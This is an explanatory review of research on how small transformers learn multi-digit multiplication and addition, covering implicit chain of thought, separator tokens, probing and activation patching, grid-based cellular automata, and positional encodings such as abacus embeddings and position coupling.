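Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote the operands and the answer with the units digit first, which lets the model carry in the usual direction. After ordinary training on the answers, the model got about 1% of products entirely right and 81% of individual digits right. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

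The model scored just as badly on its training examples, so it had not memorized them. Its accuracy levelled off after 13 passes through the data and was the same after 60.

The model mastered the units, tens and leading digits early and the hundreds digit later, but it never mastered the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading digit. If it always got the other four right, its accuracy on these four must have averaged about 62%. These four digits are in the columns that have the most digit products to add or receive the largest carries.

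Bai and colleagues tested which operand digits the model was using by changing one digit at a time and measuring the effect on its scores for each answer digit. Changing the units digit of an operand can affect every digit of a product. In the trained model, some of the effects of low operand digits on the middle digits of the answer were missing.

### Implicit chain of thought

The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy with implicit chain of thought, a method in which a model is trained on written steps but answers without writing them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method. Bai and colleagues used a simpler version that starts with the full working and gradually deletes it, which comes from Deng, Choi and Shieber's *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024).

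For 12 × 34, the working consists of the partial products 48 and 360. With the units digit first, the problem becomes 21 × 43, the partial products become 84 and 063, and the answer 408 becomes 804. The training text then loses one token at a time from the left:

| Tokens deleted | What the model learns to write after 21 × 43 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84 + 063 = 804 |
| 1 | 4 + 063 = 804 |
| 3 | 063 = 804 |
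| 5 | 3 = 804 |
| 6 | = 804 |

Once the first partial product is deleted, the model has to work it out internally, but it can still write down the second. Each deletion therefore adds only a little to what the model has to do without writing. Bai and colleagues also included running sums in the written steps, and deleted eight tokens after each pass through the data. After 13 passes, the model got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

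Deng and colleagues had applied the method to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model already trained on text. They used 808,000 examples for each operand length and, for comparison, also trained the model directly on the answers.

| Digits in each operand | Direct training | Implicit chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

Twelve layers are enough for a model to multiply two nine-digit numbers, which takes 81 single-digit multiplications, without writing out any steps. With 11-digit numbers, the model needed at least some written steps.

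Training was also sensitive to the random seed, which sets the initial conditions, and to how tokens were deleted. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their seed, one solved the task and the other failed. On seven-digit products, training failed when Deng and colleagues deleted tokens twice as fast, and it did much worse when they deleted them from the right. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn the task.

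### How the network stores digit products

Bai and colleagues then examined the successful two-layer model and found that it stores digit products in the vectors of earlier tokens, including those of the operand digits and the answer digits it has already written.

In 4728 × 3275 = 15,484,200, for example, the products in the hundreds column are 7 × 5, 2 × 7 and 8 × 2, which sum to 65. Adding the carry of 7 from the tens column gives 72, so the hundreds digit is 2. The table shows where the first layer gathers most of the digit pairs for this calculation.

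| Position in the text | Digit pairs gathered there |
|---|---|
| Units digit of the second operand | 7 and 5 |
| Hundreds digit of the second operand | 2 and 7; 8 and 2 |
| Units digit of the answer | 2 and 5; 8 and 7 |

The first layer pairs up operand digits. When the model predicts the hundreds digit, attention heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold these pairs, which gives the computation a tree structure. Bai and colleagues found such a tree for every answer digit. The standard model had no comparable structure.

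A first-layer head does not itself multiply the two digits. It produces a weighted average of their vectors,

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j ,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ represent the two digits and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the first. With suitable vectors, each of the 100 possible digit pairs gives a different average. The rest of the network can then convert that average into the product.

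The successful model's last layer also arranges the vectors for the digits in two parallel pentagons, one for the even digits and one for the odd digits. A formula with six adjustable numbers fits these vectors with a median $R^2$ of 0.99. A formula this flexible would fit ten random values with an $R^2$ of about 0.56, but 0.99 is still strong evidence of a regular pattern.

Attention maps show where information could flow, but not whether the network uses it. Bai and colleagues therefore also trained a probe to read each column's total (the column sum plus the incoming carry) from the second layer. This total determines both the column's answer digit and the next carry. The probe's errors were much smaller in the successful model than in the standard one.

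### Training the network on column totals

If the standard model fails because it never learns to track these totals, then training it to predict them should help. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = L_{\text{digits}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=0}^{7} (z_k - t_k)^2 , \qquad t_k = s_k + r_{k-1} .$$

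Here $L_{\text{digits}}$ is the ordinary loss for the answer digits, $t_k$ is the true total in column $k$, $z_k$ is a linear readout of that total from a second-layer head, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. They attached readouts to two heads and averaged the two errors.

The two-layer network now reached 99% exact match without any written steps. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards. Its attention formed a similar tree, but one head also attended simultaneously to all the digits needed for a column.

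In this experiment, only the training objective changed, while the network and the input format stayed the same. Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit products, and the network can find the right digits at this length. The standard model failed to learn a method that the same network can carry out. However, the added loss helps the network considerably by providing the carries for every training example, which the model would otherwise have to learn from the answers alone.

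Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training leads to a local optimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. A flat learning curve is consistent with this, but also with very slow training. The UChicago Data Science Institute goes further in a summary, saying that the model is trapped however long it trains and however large it is. That claim is too strong, since Bai and colleagues themselves mention a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% without written steps.

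Results on parity, the even-or-odd task that Shaw and colleagues also used, show that a model can plateau for a long time on a task it is able to represent. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on parity data that included few worked examples. With 50 bits, the models were still guessing after about ten million examples, although even a shallow transformer can represent the task. With 11 or 12 bits, models trained the same way eventually learned it. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the failure at 50 bits to too few training examples rather than too few layers or parameters. They also found that GPT-2 models stayed near zero accuracy on products of four- to seven-digit numbers when worked examples were rare.

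### Adding a space between digits

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, raised accuracy without showing the model any intermediate results. They trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on one million multiplication problems. The factors went up to 9999 and were padded with zeros to four digits. The model wrote the leading digit of the answer first. In the compact format, a problem looked like 0123\*0456=00056088. In the spaced format, a space token separated adjacent symbols.

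| Format | Training runs | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 1 | 1% |
| Spaced | 3 | 89%, 80% and 78% |

The compact and spaced formats contain the same digits in the same order. A left-to-right model predicts each token at the position just before it. In the compact format, the model must compute the next answer digit at a position that also represents the current one. In the spaced format, it computes the next digit at a space, which has no digit to represent. Satariyan and colleagues call this space the digit's prediction slot.

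As in Bai and colleagues' experiments, the models learned the outer digits first. They then learned the middle digits in the spaced format, but not in the compact format, even after 200,000 training steps.

#### The carry as an angle

In the best spaced model, the vectors at a prediction slot lie roughly on a ring. After the fourth of six layers, a vector's angle on this ring corresponds to the incoming carry. Vectors from problems with no carries cover only a short arc, while those from problems with many different carries cover most of the ring. By the last layer, the vectors group by answer digit instead.

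To test whether the model uses this information, Satariyan and colleagues copied vectors from one problem into another, a method called activation patching. Suppose the digit products in a column sum to 65 in both problems, but the incoming carry is 10 in one and 5 in the other:

| | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 65 | 10 | 75 | 5 |
| Second problem | 65 | 5 | 70 | 0 |

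The researchers ran the model on the first problem but replaced the vector at one position, after one layer, with the vector from the second problem. If the model then writes 0 instead of 5, the copied vector has transferred the effect of the smaller carry. The two problems' column sums have to match, because a different sum would also change the digit. The sums matched exactly in 90% to 96% of pairs.

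For the thousands digit, copying the vector at the prediction slot transferred the carry in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Copying any other single position at these layers had almost no effect. (Copying after the last layer always transfers the answer, so it is not evidence.) The model therefore uses this vector to determine the digit, and the ring is not merely correlated with the digit.

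The carry for the ten-thousands digit takes a different route. It first appears at the slot where the model predicts the hundred-thousands digit. The model writes that digit just before the ten-thousands digit, and both depend on the same carry. Copying that slot after the third or fourth layer changed the ten-thousands digit in 36% to 39% of cases. Copying the ten-thousands digit's own slot had no effect until after the fifth layer, where it changed the digit in only 15% of cases.

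Because the column sums match, the test can't show whether the vector holds the carry or the column's total. Either would change the digit in the same way. It also doesn't show how the network computes the carry.

Most of the remaining errors are in the thousands and ten-thousands digits, and nearly all are off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. The vectors for the digits 0 to 9 lie on a circle in order of value, so a slightly wrong angle would also produce a neighbouring digit. Wen and colleagues similarly attribute carry errors in addition to a small error in a continuous quantity.

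#### Why the spaces might help

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help because they give each digit a free prediction slot. But the spaces also lengthen each problem from 18 tokens to 35, which gives the network more positions at which to compute, and they change the distances between digits. No experiment separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by putting spaces only in the operands or only in the answer, or by using a different filler token.

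The gap of almost 80 percentage points is much larger than the spread between the three spaced runs, so it is probably real. But there was only one compact run, and Deng and colleagues' nine-digit runs show that changing the seed can turn success into failure.

The closest test of the extra-computation explanation comes from Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They trained GPT-2-sized models from scratch on products of numbers with up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The units digit came first, so the zeros followed the real digits:

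2 1 0 0 \* 4 3 0 0 = 8 0 4 0 0 0 0 0

This example, padded to four digits, means 12 × 34 = 408. The zeros after the second operand add no information, but by the time the model reaches them, it has read both numbers and can start computing the product.

With ordinary training, more padding improved accuracy, which reached 99% when multiplying two five-digit numbers. Wu and colleagues also tried "myopic" training, in which errors on later tokens do not affect how the network learns to compute at earlier ones. With this training, the same padding lowered accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 39% to 5%. Extra tokens therefore seem to help when training teaches the network to use them to prepare results for later tokens. The spaces could help in the same way, but this test does not settle the question because the padding zeros were mostly in different places.

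### Digit order, depth and easy problems

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, started with an easier task, multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit. A one-layer transformer with three attention heads got 89.8% of answers right when it wrote the leading digit first and 99.3% when it wrote the units first. With the leading digit first, its heads covered only three neighbouring digits of the five-digit number, too few to account for a carry that starts further to the right, as in 47134 × 9 = 424206. With the units first, one head attended mainly to answer digits already written, which helped with longer carries.

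A 2026 follow-up, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, tested what each head does by replacing its output with its average over the data. One head was essential for multiplying single digits, another for carrying once, and the third for passing a carry on.

The one-layer model failed when both operands had five digits. An experiment with different multipliers shows where the trouble lies. Some had non-zero digits only at the two ends, as in 57257 × 30002. This product is the sum of two partial products:

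| | |
|---|---|
| 57257 × 2 | 114,514 |
| 57257 × 30000 | 1,717,710,000 |
| Sum | 1,717,824,514 |

The non-zero parts of the two partial products overlap only in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns. On problems of this type, the units-first model got just 34% of the ten-thousands digits and 43% of the hundred-thousands digits right, but at least 96% of the digits in every other place. The operands were long in every case, so length alone does not explain the errors. The difficulty is in adding several products in the same column, which a single layer could not do reliably. (*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) found something similar with written working, where a model got the digit products in 983 × 43 right but failed to add up the partial products in one step.)

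More layers helped, especially with the units digit first. These are the results for two five-digit numbers:

| Layers | Leading digit first | Units digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

Writing the units first saves layers because the model can use the digits it has already written.

The third change was to include more easy problems, in which the multiplier has at most one nonzero digit. Without them, Qiu and colleagues' deeper model scored 1.6% with the leading digit first and 8.7% with the units first. With them, it scored 64.9% and 99.9%. The 64.9% also appears in the table comparing numbers of layers, so the results in that table probably depend on the easy problems too. The follow-up lists 79.1% for extra depth and 99.9% for extra depth with reversed digits but doesn't mention the easy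 problems, so depth may look more effective than it is. Too many easy problems lowered accuracy because the model had too little practice on hard ones.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares results for two four-digit numbers when the model saw no intermediate results in training. "Examples" means different training problems.

| Study | Layers | Examples | First digit written | Exact match |
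|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 or 12 | 80,800 | Units | About 1% |
| Deng and colleagues | 12 (pretrained) | 808,000 | Units | 29% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, compact | 6 | 1 million | Leading | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, spaced | 6 | 1 million | Leading | 78–89% |
| Wu and colleagues | 12 | 10 million | Units | 100% |

The last row shows that transformers can learn four-digit multiplication from problems and answers alone. When a study reports that a model "cannot learn" the task, this means that the model did not learn it with the training recipe used in that study.

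The amount of data is one likely reason for the differences. Wu and colleagues used over 120 times as many examples as Bai and colleagues. The mix of problems also differed. Deng and colleagues trained only on operands of the full length, whereas Wu and colleagues chose each operand's length evenly from one to eight digits, so their training data included many short, easy products. They report that this mix worked better than others. Easy problems also had a large effect in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the mix matters.

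The mix of easy and hard problems may matter more than the amount of data. Qiu and colleagues describe training for 2,000 steps of 64 problems each, or 128,000 problems. If their deepest models followed this schedule, they reached 99.9% on five-digit products with little more data than Bai and colleagues used for four-digit ones. No study has varied the amount of data and the share of easy problems independently while keeping the model and format fixed.

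Models can succeed without separate space tokens. Wu and colleagues put spaces between digits, but GPT-2's tokenizer joins each space to the digit after it, so the model had no extra tokens to predict between digits. Models can also succeed without writing the units first, since Satariyan and colleagues' models, which used spaces, wrote the leading digit first. Separate space tokens and units-first order may still make learning easier, particularly for small models.

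The attention tree is only one way to do the task. Myopic training does not encourage a model to store products at earlier tokens, yet Wu and colleagues' 12-layer model got 100% on four-digit products with myopic training too. A deep network may be able to do more of the computation at the answer digits themselves. The two kinds of training differed at five digits, where ordinary training gave 98% accuracy and myopic training about 45%.

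Even with the best of these recipes, the model that Wu and colleagues trained on numbers of up to eight digits got every product of two eight-digit numbers wrong. When it multiplied a four-digit number and an eight-digit number, it was 99% accurate if the four-digit number came first but 51% accurate if it came second. Swapping the operands leaves every column sum and carry unchanged, so the extra errors must have come from how the model located or combined the digits.

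### Multiplication on a grid

According to Bai and colleagues, the models lack the ability to handle long-range dependencies, where an answer digit depends on operand digits far away in the text. Wei (2026) disagrees in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the long range is a "mirage" created by writing numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer. In long multiplication on paper, by contrast, each step involves only a few neighbouring digits.

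To support this, Wei arranges binary multiplication on a grid. For two $n$-bit numbers, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ starts with the product $a_i b_j$, which is 0 or 1. A cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell follows the same rule based on its neighbours, then does the rest in repeated steps:

- Each value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left. This keeps $i + j$ constant, so every product reaches the first column in the row for its place value.
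- Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below.

For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1. The first column changes as follows, with the units at the left:

| Step | Units | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The products from the second column arrive in the first step. The 2 in the twos place then carries into the fours place, which makes a 2 there, and that 2 carries into the eights place. The result is 1001 in binary, or 9.

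Wei trained a neural network with 321 parameters to apply this rule, using numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The network then got every tested product right, with operands of up to 4,096 bits (over 1,200 decimal digits). All ten training runs with different seeds succeeded.

#### What the grid makes easier

The network had much less to learn than a transformer that reads two numbers, because the grid already contained every digit product and its layout fixed their alignment. The network only had to move the products, add them and carry. Multiplying two binary digits is trivial, so the alignment probably helped more than the ready-made products.

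Wei also trained the network on correct intermediate states, by running the true rule for a random number of steps and having the network predict the next state. This is closer to showing a model worked examples, or to Bai and colleagues' training on column totals, than to training on problems and answers alone.

The automaton can also take as many steps as it needs. It took 18 steps for 16-bit numbers and 4,106 for 4,096-bit numbers, while a transformer has the same number of layers per pass at any length. Because products reach the first column one at a time, the automaton never has to add a whole column at once. A cell in the first column keeps at most 1 and receives a carry of at most 1 and at most one new product, so its value never exceeds 3. Long numbers therefore create almost no situations for the network that short ones do not, but a transformer that computes a middle digit in one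 pass has to combine more products as the numbers get longer.

Changing the units digit of an operand can still change the leading digit of the product, whatever the layout. On the grid, the effect moves one cell per step instead of crossing the whole number at once. Wei accepts this but doesn't count such gradual movement as long-range dependency, so the disagreement is partly about what the term means. Both sides are right, because a transformer with a few layers has to bring together distant digits, as Bai and colleagues say, while a machine with enough steps doesn't have to do so in any single step.

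Wei's other experiments show that the grid alone does not enable a network to handle grids larger than those in training. Two-layer transformers with different positional encodings, Mamba (a network that scans its input in order) and a simple network that processes each cell separately all received the same grids and training, and all failed on larger grids. According to Wei, each had learned the single step perfectly and failed only when repeating it. This can't be true of the simple network, which receives no information from the neighbouring cells from which values arrive, so the reported accuracy on single steps deserves some caution.

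Results from an older system, the Neural GPU, suggest that repeated local steps matter more than the grid of products. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) introduced the system, which also repeats a local operation more times for longer inputs. It reads the two binary numbers as an ordinary sequence, without precomputed products. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, the best models multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error in the tests. Decimal multiplication was harder, but *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) reports on five models trained on five-digit products with each decimal digit coded in binary, two of which had error rates below 1% at 50 digits.

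Tests on random numbers can miss rare failures. Price (2016) found in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* that a model with near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit decimal products could fail on 2 × 2 when both numbers had many leading zeros. Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits. But the values on Wei's grid stay small and each update depends only on a three-by-three block of cells, so there are only a few thousand possible blocks. Checking the network on all of them would show whether it multiplies correctly at every length.

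## Experiments that tell the model each digit's place value

If models that read numbers digit by digit get long sums wrong because they pair the wrong digits, they should improve when given information about which digits belong together. Researchers can supply this information through the positional encoding without changing the tokens. With this method, small models trained to add numbers of up to 20 or 30 digits have been able to add numbers of 100 or 200 digits. In multiplication, the method has extended models to longer numbers only when one of the two numbers is short or when the model also writes out intermediate steps.

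### Ordinary positional encodings on longer sums

Positional encodings differ in how they behave on texts longer than any in training. Some relative encodings add a term $b(i,j)$ to the attention score between a token at position $i$ and an earlier token at position $j$.

| Encoding | Position information | On text longer than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A vector for each position, added to the token's vector | Later positions have vectors that never appeared in training |
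| RoPE | A rotation of the compared vectors, by an angle that grows with position | Longer distances give rotations that never appeared in training |
| T5 relative | A learned $b$ for each distance, with one shared value beyond a threshold | Distant tokens all get the same $b$ |
| ALiBi | $b = -r\,(i-j)$ | Distant tokens get ever lower scores |
| FIRE | $b = f\!\left(\dfrac{\log(c(i-j)+1)}{\log(c\max(i,L)+1)}\right)$ | The fraction still lies between 0 and 1 |
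| None | Only the rule that tokens attend backwards | The network has to infer position |

In the formula for FIRE, $f$ is a small learned network, and $c$ and $L$ are learned numbers. Dividing by a term that grows with position keeps the input to $f$ within the range covered in training.

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared all of these except FIRE. They trained models with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including addition with a space between digits, and tested them on inputs up to twice as long as those in training. The models without positional encoding ranked first overall, closely followed by those with T5's relative encoding. ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE and absolute encoding did poorly. But on addition, the models without positional encoding reached only 1.125 times the training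 length, or nine digits after training on eight.

These failures occur partly because longer texts contain positions the network has never processed. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, cite an earlier proof that RoPE's attention scores can explode at unfamiliar distances. They argue that with absolute encoding, the vectors for later positions extend into directions the network had used only for a token's content.

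Huang and colleagues note that Kazemnejad and colleagues' test put absolute encoding at a disadvantage because training covered only the early positions. When training covers every position, Huang and colleagues find absolute encoding more capable than no encoding, in theory and in their experiments on other tasks.

Learning all the position vectors isn't enough for a model to solve sums much longer than those in training, however. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, started each training sum at a random position so that the models learned all the vectors, but they still failed on these longer sums. Models without positional encoding failed too.

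The remaining difficulty is that matching digits are further apart in longer sums. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) isolated the effect of distance in a copying task. The text was always 256 tokens long, so every position was familiar, but the distance varied between the original tokens and the place where the model had to repeat them. After training on distances of 15 to 25, models with RoPE, ALiBi or no positional encoding all did well within that range. At other distances, models with no positional encoding did best and those with RoPE did worst.

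The ranking depends on the task and the training. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), ALiBi did best on most of the longer algorithmic tasks, with FIRE close behind, and RoPE scored near the bottom. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), when models also trained on longer examples of a related task, those with RoPE transferred the ability to handle long inputs better than those without positional encoding.

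### Position hints and random seeds

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, argued that models trained on short numbers learn to rely on absolute position and therefore make errors on longer ones. They tried to reduce this reliance by inserting spaces at random between digits, which extended addition from 10 digits to only 11 or 12.

"Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic" reports training a 100-million-parameter model on 300,000 examples to multiply numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly, without written steps, by changing the position information or the way numbers were written. Ordinary training in the same setting would produce a model that fails at four digits. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the operands were also padded with zeros to equal lengths, and it covers only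 lengths that appeared in the training data.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found that models trained on 10-digit addition often added the digits next to the correct ones when given 11-digit numbers. Placing matching operand digits side by side in the input did not help, because the models then made the same kind of error in the answer. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry.

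They then combined FIRE with the position hints from the RASP-L study, which put the same letter before digits with the same place value. They also wrote the units digit first and, during training, spread the position numbers randomly over a wider range. The table shows how far the best models generalized to longer numbers.

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums with good accuracy |
|---|---|
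| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

The best of ten models trained on 40 digits got over 98% of 100-digit sums right. Without the hints, models failed on longer sums whichever position encoding they used, and those with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums.

The method was also unreliable. All ten models had the same training data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All were perfect at the lengths used in training, but some were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others had dropped to zero accuracy by 90 digits. Changing the order of the data could also make the method fail where it had succeeded. More parameters did not fix this. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums and beat one with 268 million.

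Good and bad models were indistinguishable on shorter sums, so the training data did not determine which method a network learned. Place-value hints also double the length of the answer, and the model has to write each one correctly.

### Abacus embeddings

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, moved this information out of the text and into the positional encoding. Their method, abacus embeddings, has three parts:

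1. All numbers are written with the units digit first, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 356 + 94 = 207.
2. Each digit gets a label that counts from the start of its own number. The units digit is therefore 1, the tens digit 2 and the hundreds digit 3 in every number. Other symbols get 0. The network learns a vector for each label and adds it to the digit's vector.
3. In training, the count starts from a random number between 1 and 100 instead of 1. The start is the same for all numbers in a sum, so digits of equal place value still share a label.

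For 653 + 49 = 702, the labels are as follows.

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Abacus label in testing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Abacus label in training, starting at 37 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 0 | 37 | 38 | 0 | 37 | 38 | 39 |

With ordinary position numbering, the tens digits are at positions 2, 6 and 9, and these positions change with the length of the operands. With abacus labels, the tens digits always share the same label, so the network can find them just by matching labels.

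Because the starting label is random, short sums also train the labels used in long sums. A 20-digit number whose labels start at 100 uses labels 100 to 119. Across many different starts, training covers every label in a 100-digit number. If the labels always started at 1, training would never use any above 21.

#### Results on addition

McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer models for 24 hours on one graphics processor, using 20 million sums with operands of up to 20 digits. They tested the models on longer operands of up to 100 digits, including pairs of unequal length. With abacus embeddings, a standard transformer got 92.9% of these sums exactly right. Feeding the original input into every layer halved the error rate, and combining this with running a block of eight layers twice raised accuracy to 99.1%.

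The results were much more stable than with position hints. The figures are averages of three runs instead of the best of ten, and in a further test all five models scored at least 95% on sums of up to 120 digits.

The length of the numbers a model could add depended on the range of the random start. Models trained with a maximum start of 25, 50 or 75 instead of 100 failed at correspondingly shorter lengths. Raising the maximum and training on somewhat longer numbers produced models that could add numbers of over 200 digits, though they struggled with the highest labels, which rarely occur in training. The limit on length therefore depended mostly on which labels the model had learned.

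A simpler task tests alignment without any carrying. The model receives two strings that are all zeros except for a single 1 in one of them, such as 001 and 00000. It has to write a string as long as the longer one with the 1 in the same place, here 00100. Models with Abacus embeddings generalized to much longer strings than models with FIRE or no encoding here too, which supports the view that the embeddings help by aligning digits. Accuracy was lower than on addition, mostly because the models wrote one zero too many or too few. McLeish and colleagues suspect that long runs of the same token cause this error.

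#### Combining abacus embeddings with FIRE and RoPE

A general-purpose model also needs position information for words, so it would have to combine abacus embeddings with another encoding. McLeish and colleagues added abacus embeddings to 16-layer models with RoPE or FIRE and again trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. The embeddings improved the RoPE model's performance on longer sums to a limited extent, and they let the FIRE model add far longer numbers than it could with FIRE alone.

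### Position coupling

Cho and colleagues developed a nearly identical method, position coupling, at about the same time. It gives the same label to digits of equal place value in the operands and the answer. The operands keep their usual order, and only the answer is reversed to start with the units digit. The method also pads the operands with zeros to equal length and gives the answer one extra digit, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070.

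| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Here the labels start at 6, a number chosen at random, as in the abacus method. The units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have label 8. The plus and equals signs have label 9, one more than the units, so the model can use the same simple rule throughout the answer, whether the numbers have three digits or 200. The next digit to write is always in the column whose label is one lower than the current token's.

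#### Training and test lengths

Cho and colleagues trained the models from scratch to add two numbers, and counted a length as solved if the median accuracy over eight runs exceeded 95%.

| Longest operands in training | Longest operands solved |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits |

The test stopped at 200 digits, so the last two rows may understate what these single-layer models could do. In a separate experiment, training on up to 160 digits gave strong results at 500 digits.

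Position hints did much worse in the same study. Models trained with hints on numbers of up to 30 digits did not generalize past 50 digits and failed completely from 70. However, the study paired the hints with absolute positional encoding or no positional encoding, not with the FIRE setup that had worked best for Zhou and colleagues.

The figures for position coupling are somewhat generous, because Cho and colleagues picked the version of the model from each training run that did best on a validation set of 200-digit sums. The model was not trained on sums that long, but a user who had only short sums could not pick a version this way.

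#### One layer is enough

Cho and colleagues also proved that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can add numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where $d \ge 21$ is the width of the network. A width of 64 is enough for more than eight million digits. The theorem requires the labels, the padding and the reversed answer, and it applies to a simplified transformer without the normalization steps of a real one. It shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

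In the proof, one head computes the column sum and the other computes the carry. Suppose the model has written the 2 and 0 of 702 and must now produce the hundreds digit. The first head attends to the operands' hundreds digits, 6 and 0, which sum to 6. The second head attends to the tens digits, 5 and 4, and to the 0 already written in the tens place. Since 5 + 4 = 9 but the answer has a 0, the tens must have totalled 10, which carries 1 into the hundreds. The next digit is therefore 6 + 1 = 7.

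Trained one-layer models had attention patterns very similar to those in the proof, with one head attending to the column being added and the other to the column before it. Training therefore probably finds much the same method as the proof, although attention patterns alone don't show how the network uses the digits.

Without any position information, a one-layer model cannot do the task. The vector at the equals sign depends only on which tokens came before, not on their order. The model must therefore give the same first digit for 653 + 049 and 356 + 049, although the correct first digits (the units) are 2 and 5. Cho and colleagues calculate that such a network can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right. The proof does not cover deeper networks, which can infer some position information in their first layer.

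### How much of the gain comes from alignment

These results are strong evidence that alignment limits ordinary single-digit models on long sums. The tokens are the same as in those models, and one layer is enough to carry once labels show which digits to add. But most of the experiments also write the units digit first, which makes carrying easier. This order is partly a practical necessity. Nogueira and colleagues tried an early form of place-value encoding in 2021 and found that they could not label the answer at test time, because the leading digit's place value depends on how many digits follow, and those haven't been generated yet. Writing the units first avoids this problem because the first digit's place value is always the same.

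Padding the answer to a fixed length also solves this problem, so Cho and colleagues could test the usual digit order. In that order, one-layer models with coupled labels did slightly worse even at the lengths they had trained on, and they didn't generalize to numbers as long. Six-layer models did better. The labels therefore don't remove the difficulty of working out carries in advance, but a deeper network can partly make up for it.

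*Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) separates alignment from digit order more cleanly. All of its models use RoPE, have four layers and write the units digit first. In one version, whenever the model is about to write a digit, it also receives the operands' digits from that column. These digits are already in the input, so this adds only their alignment.

| Input | Accuracy at the three shorter lengths | Accuracy at the three longer lengths |
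|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens only | 98.5%, 99%, 92.5% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Digit tokens and the digits of the current column | 99%, 99%, 99% | 100%, 98.5%, 89% |

The test mixed addition and subtraction, with 200 problems at each length and one training run per model. A single run is weak evidence on its own, since results with position hints depended heavily on the seed, but the success of three other ways of supplying the column's digits supports the result. One of the three did fall to 0% at the greatest length, because it stored the whole number in a format that is exact only up to about 16 digits.

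Encodings that improve position information in general, without marking place value, have helped much less. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) introduces TAPE, an encoding in which position information also depends on the content of the text. In the paper's addition test, after training on sums of up to 40 digits, FIRE averaged 26.98% accuracy and TAPE about 33%, a relative improvement of 21.6%.

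Shimizu and colleagues took positions from a fixed range of decimal numbers, so that longer texts stay within the same range. They chose the positions at random in training and spaced them evenly in testing. On texts twice as long as those in training, this method reached about 80% accuracy on a copying task. The benefit was smaller on addition, where scaling ordinary positions down to fit the training range worked slightly better.

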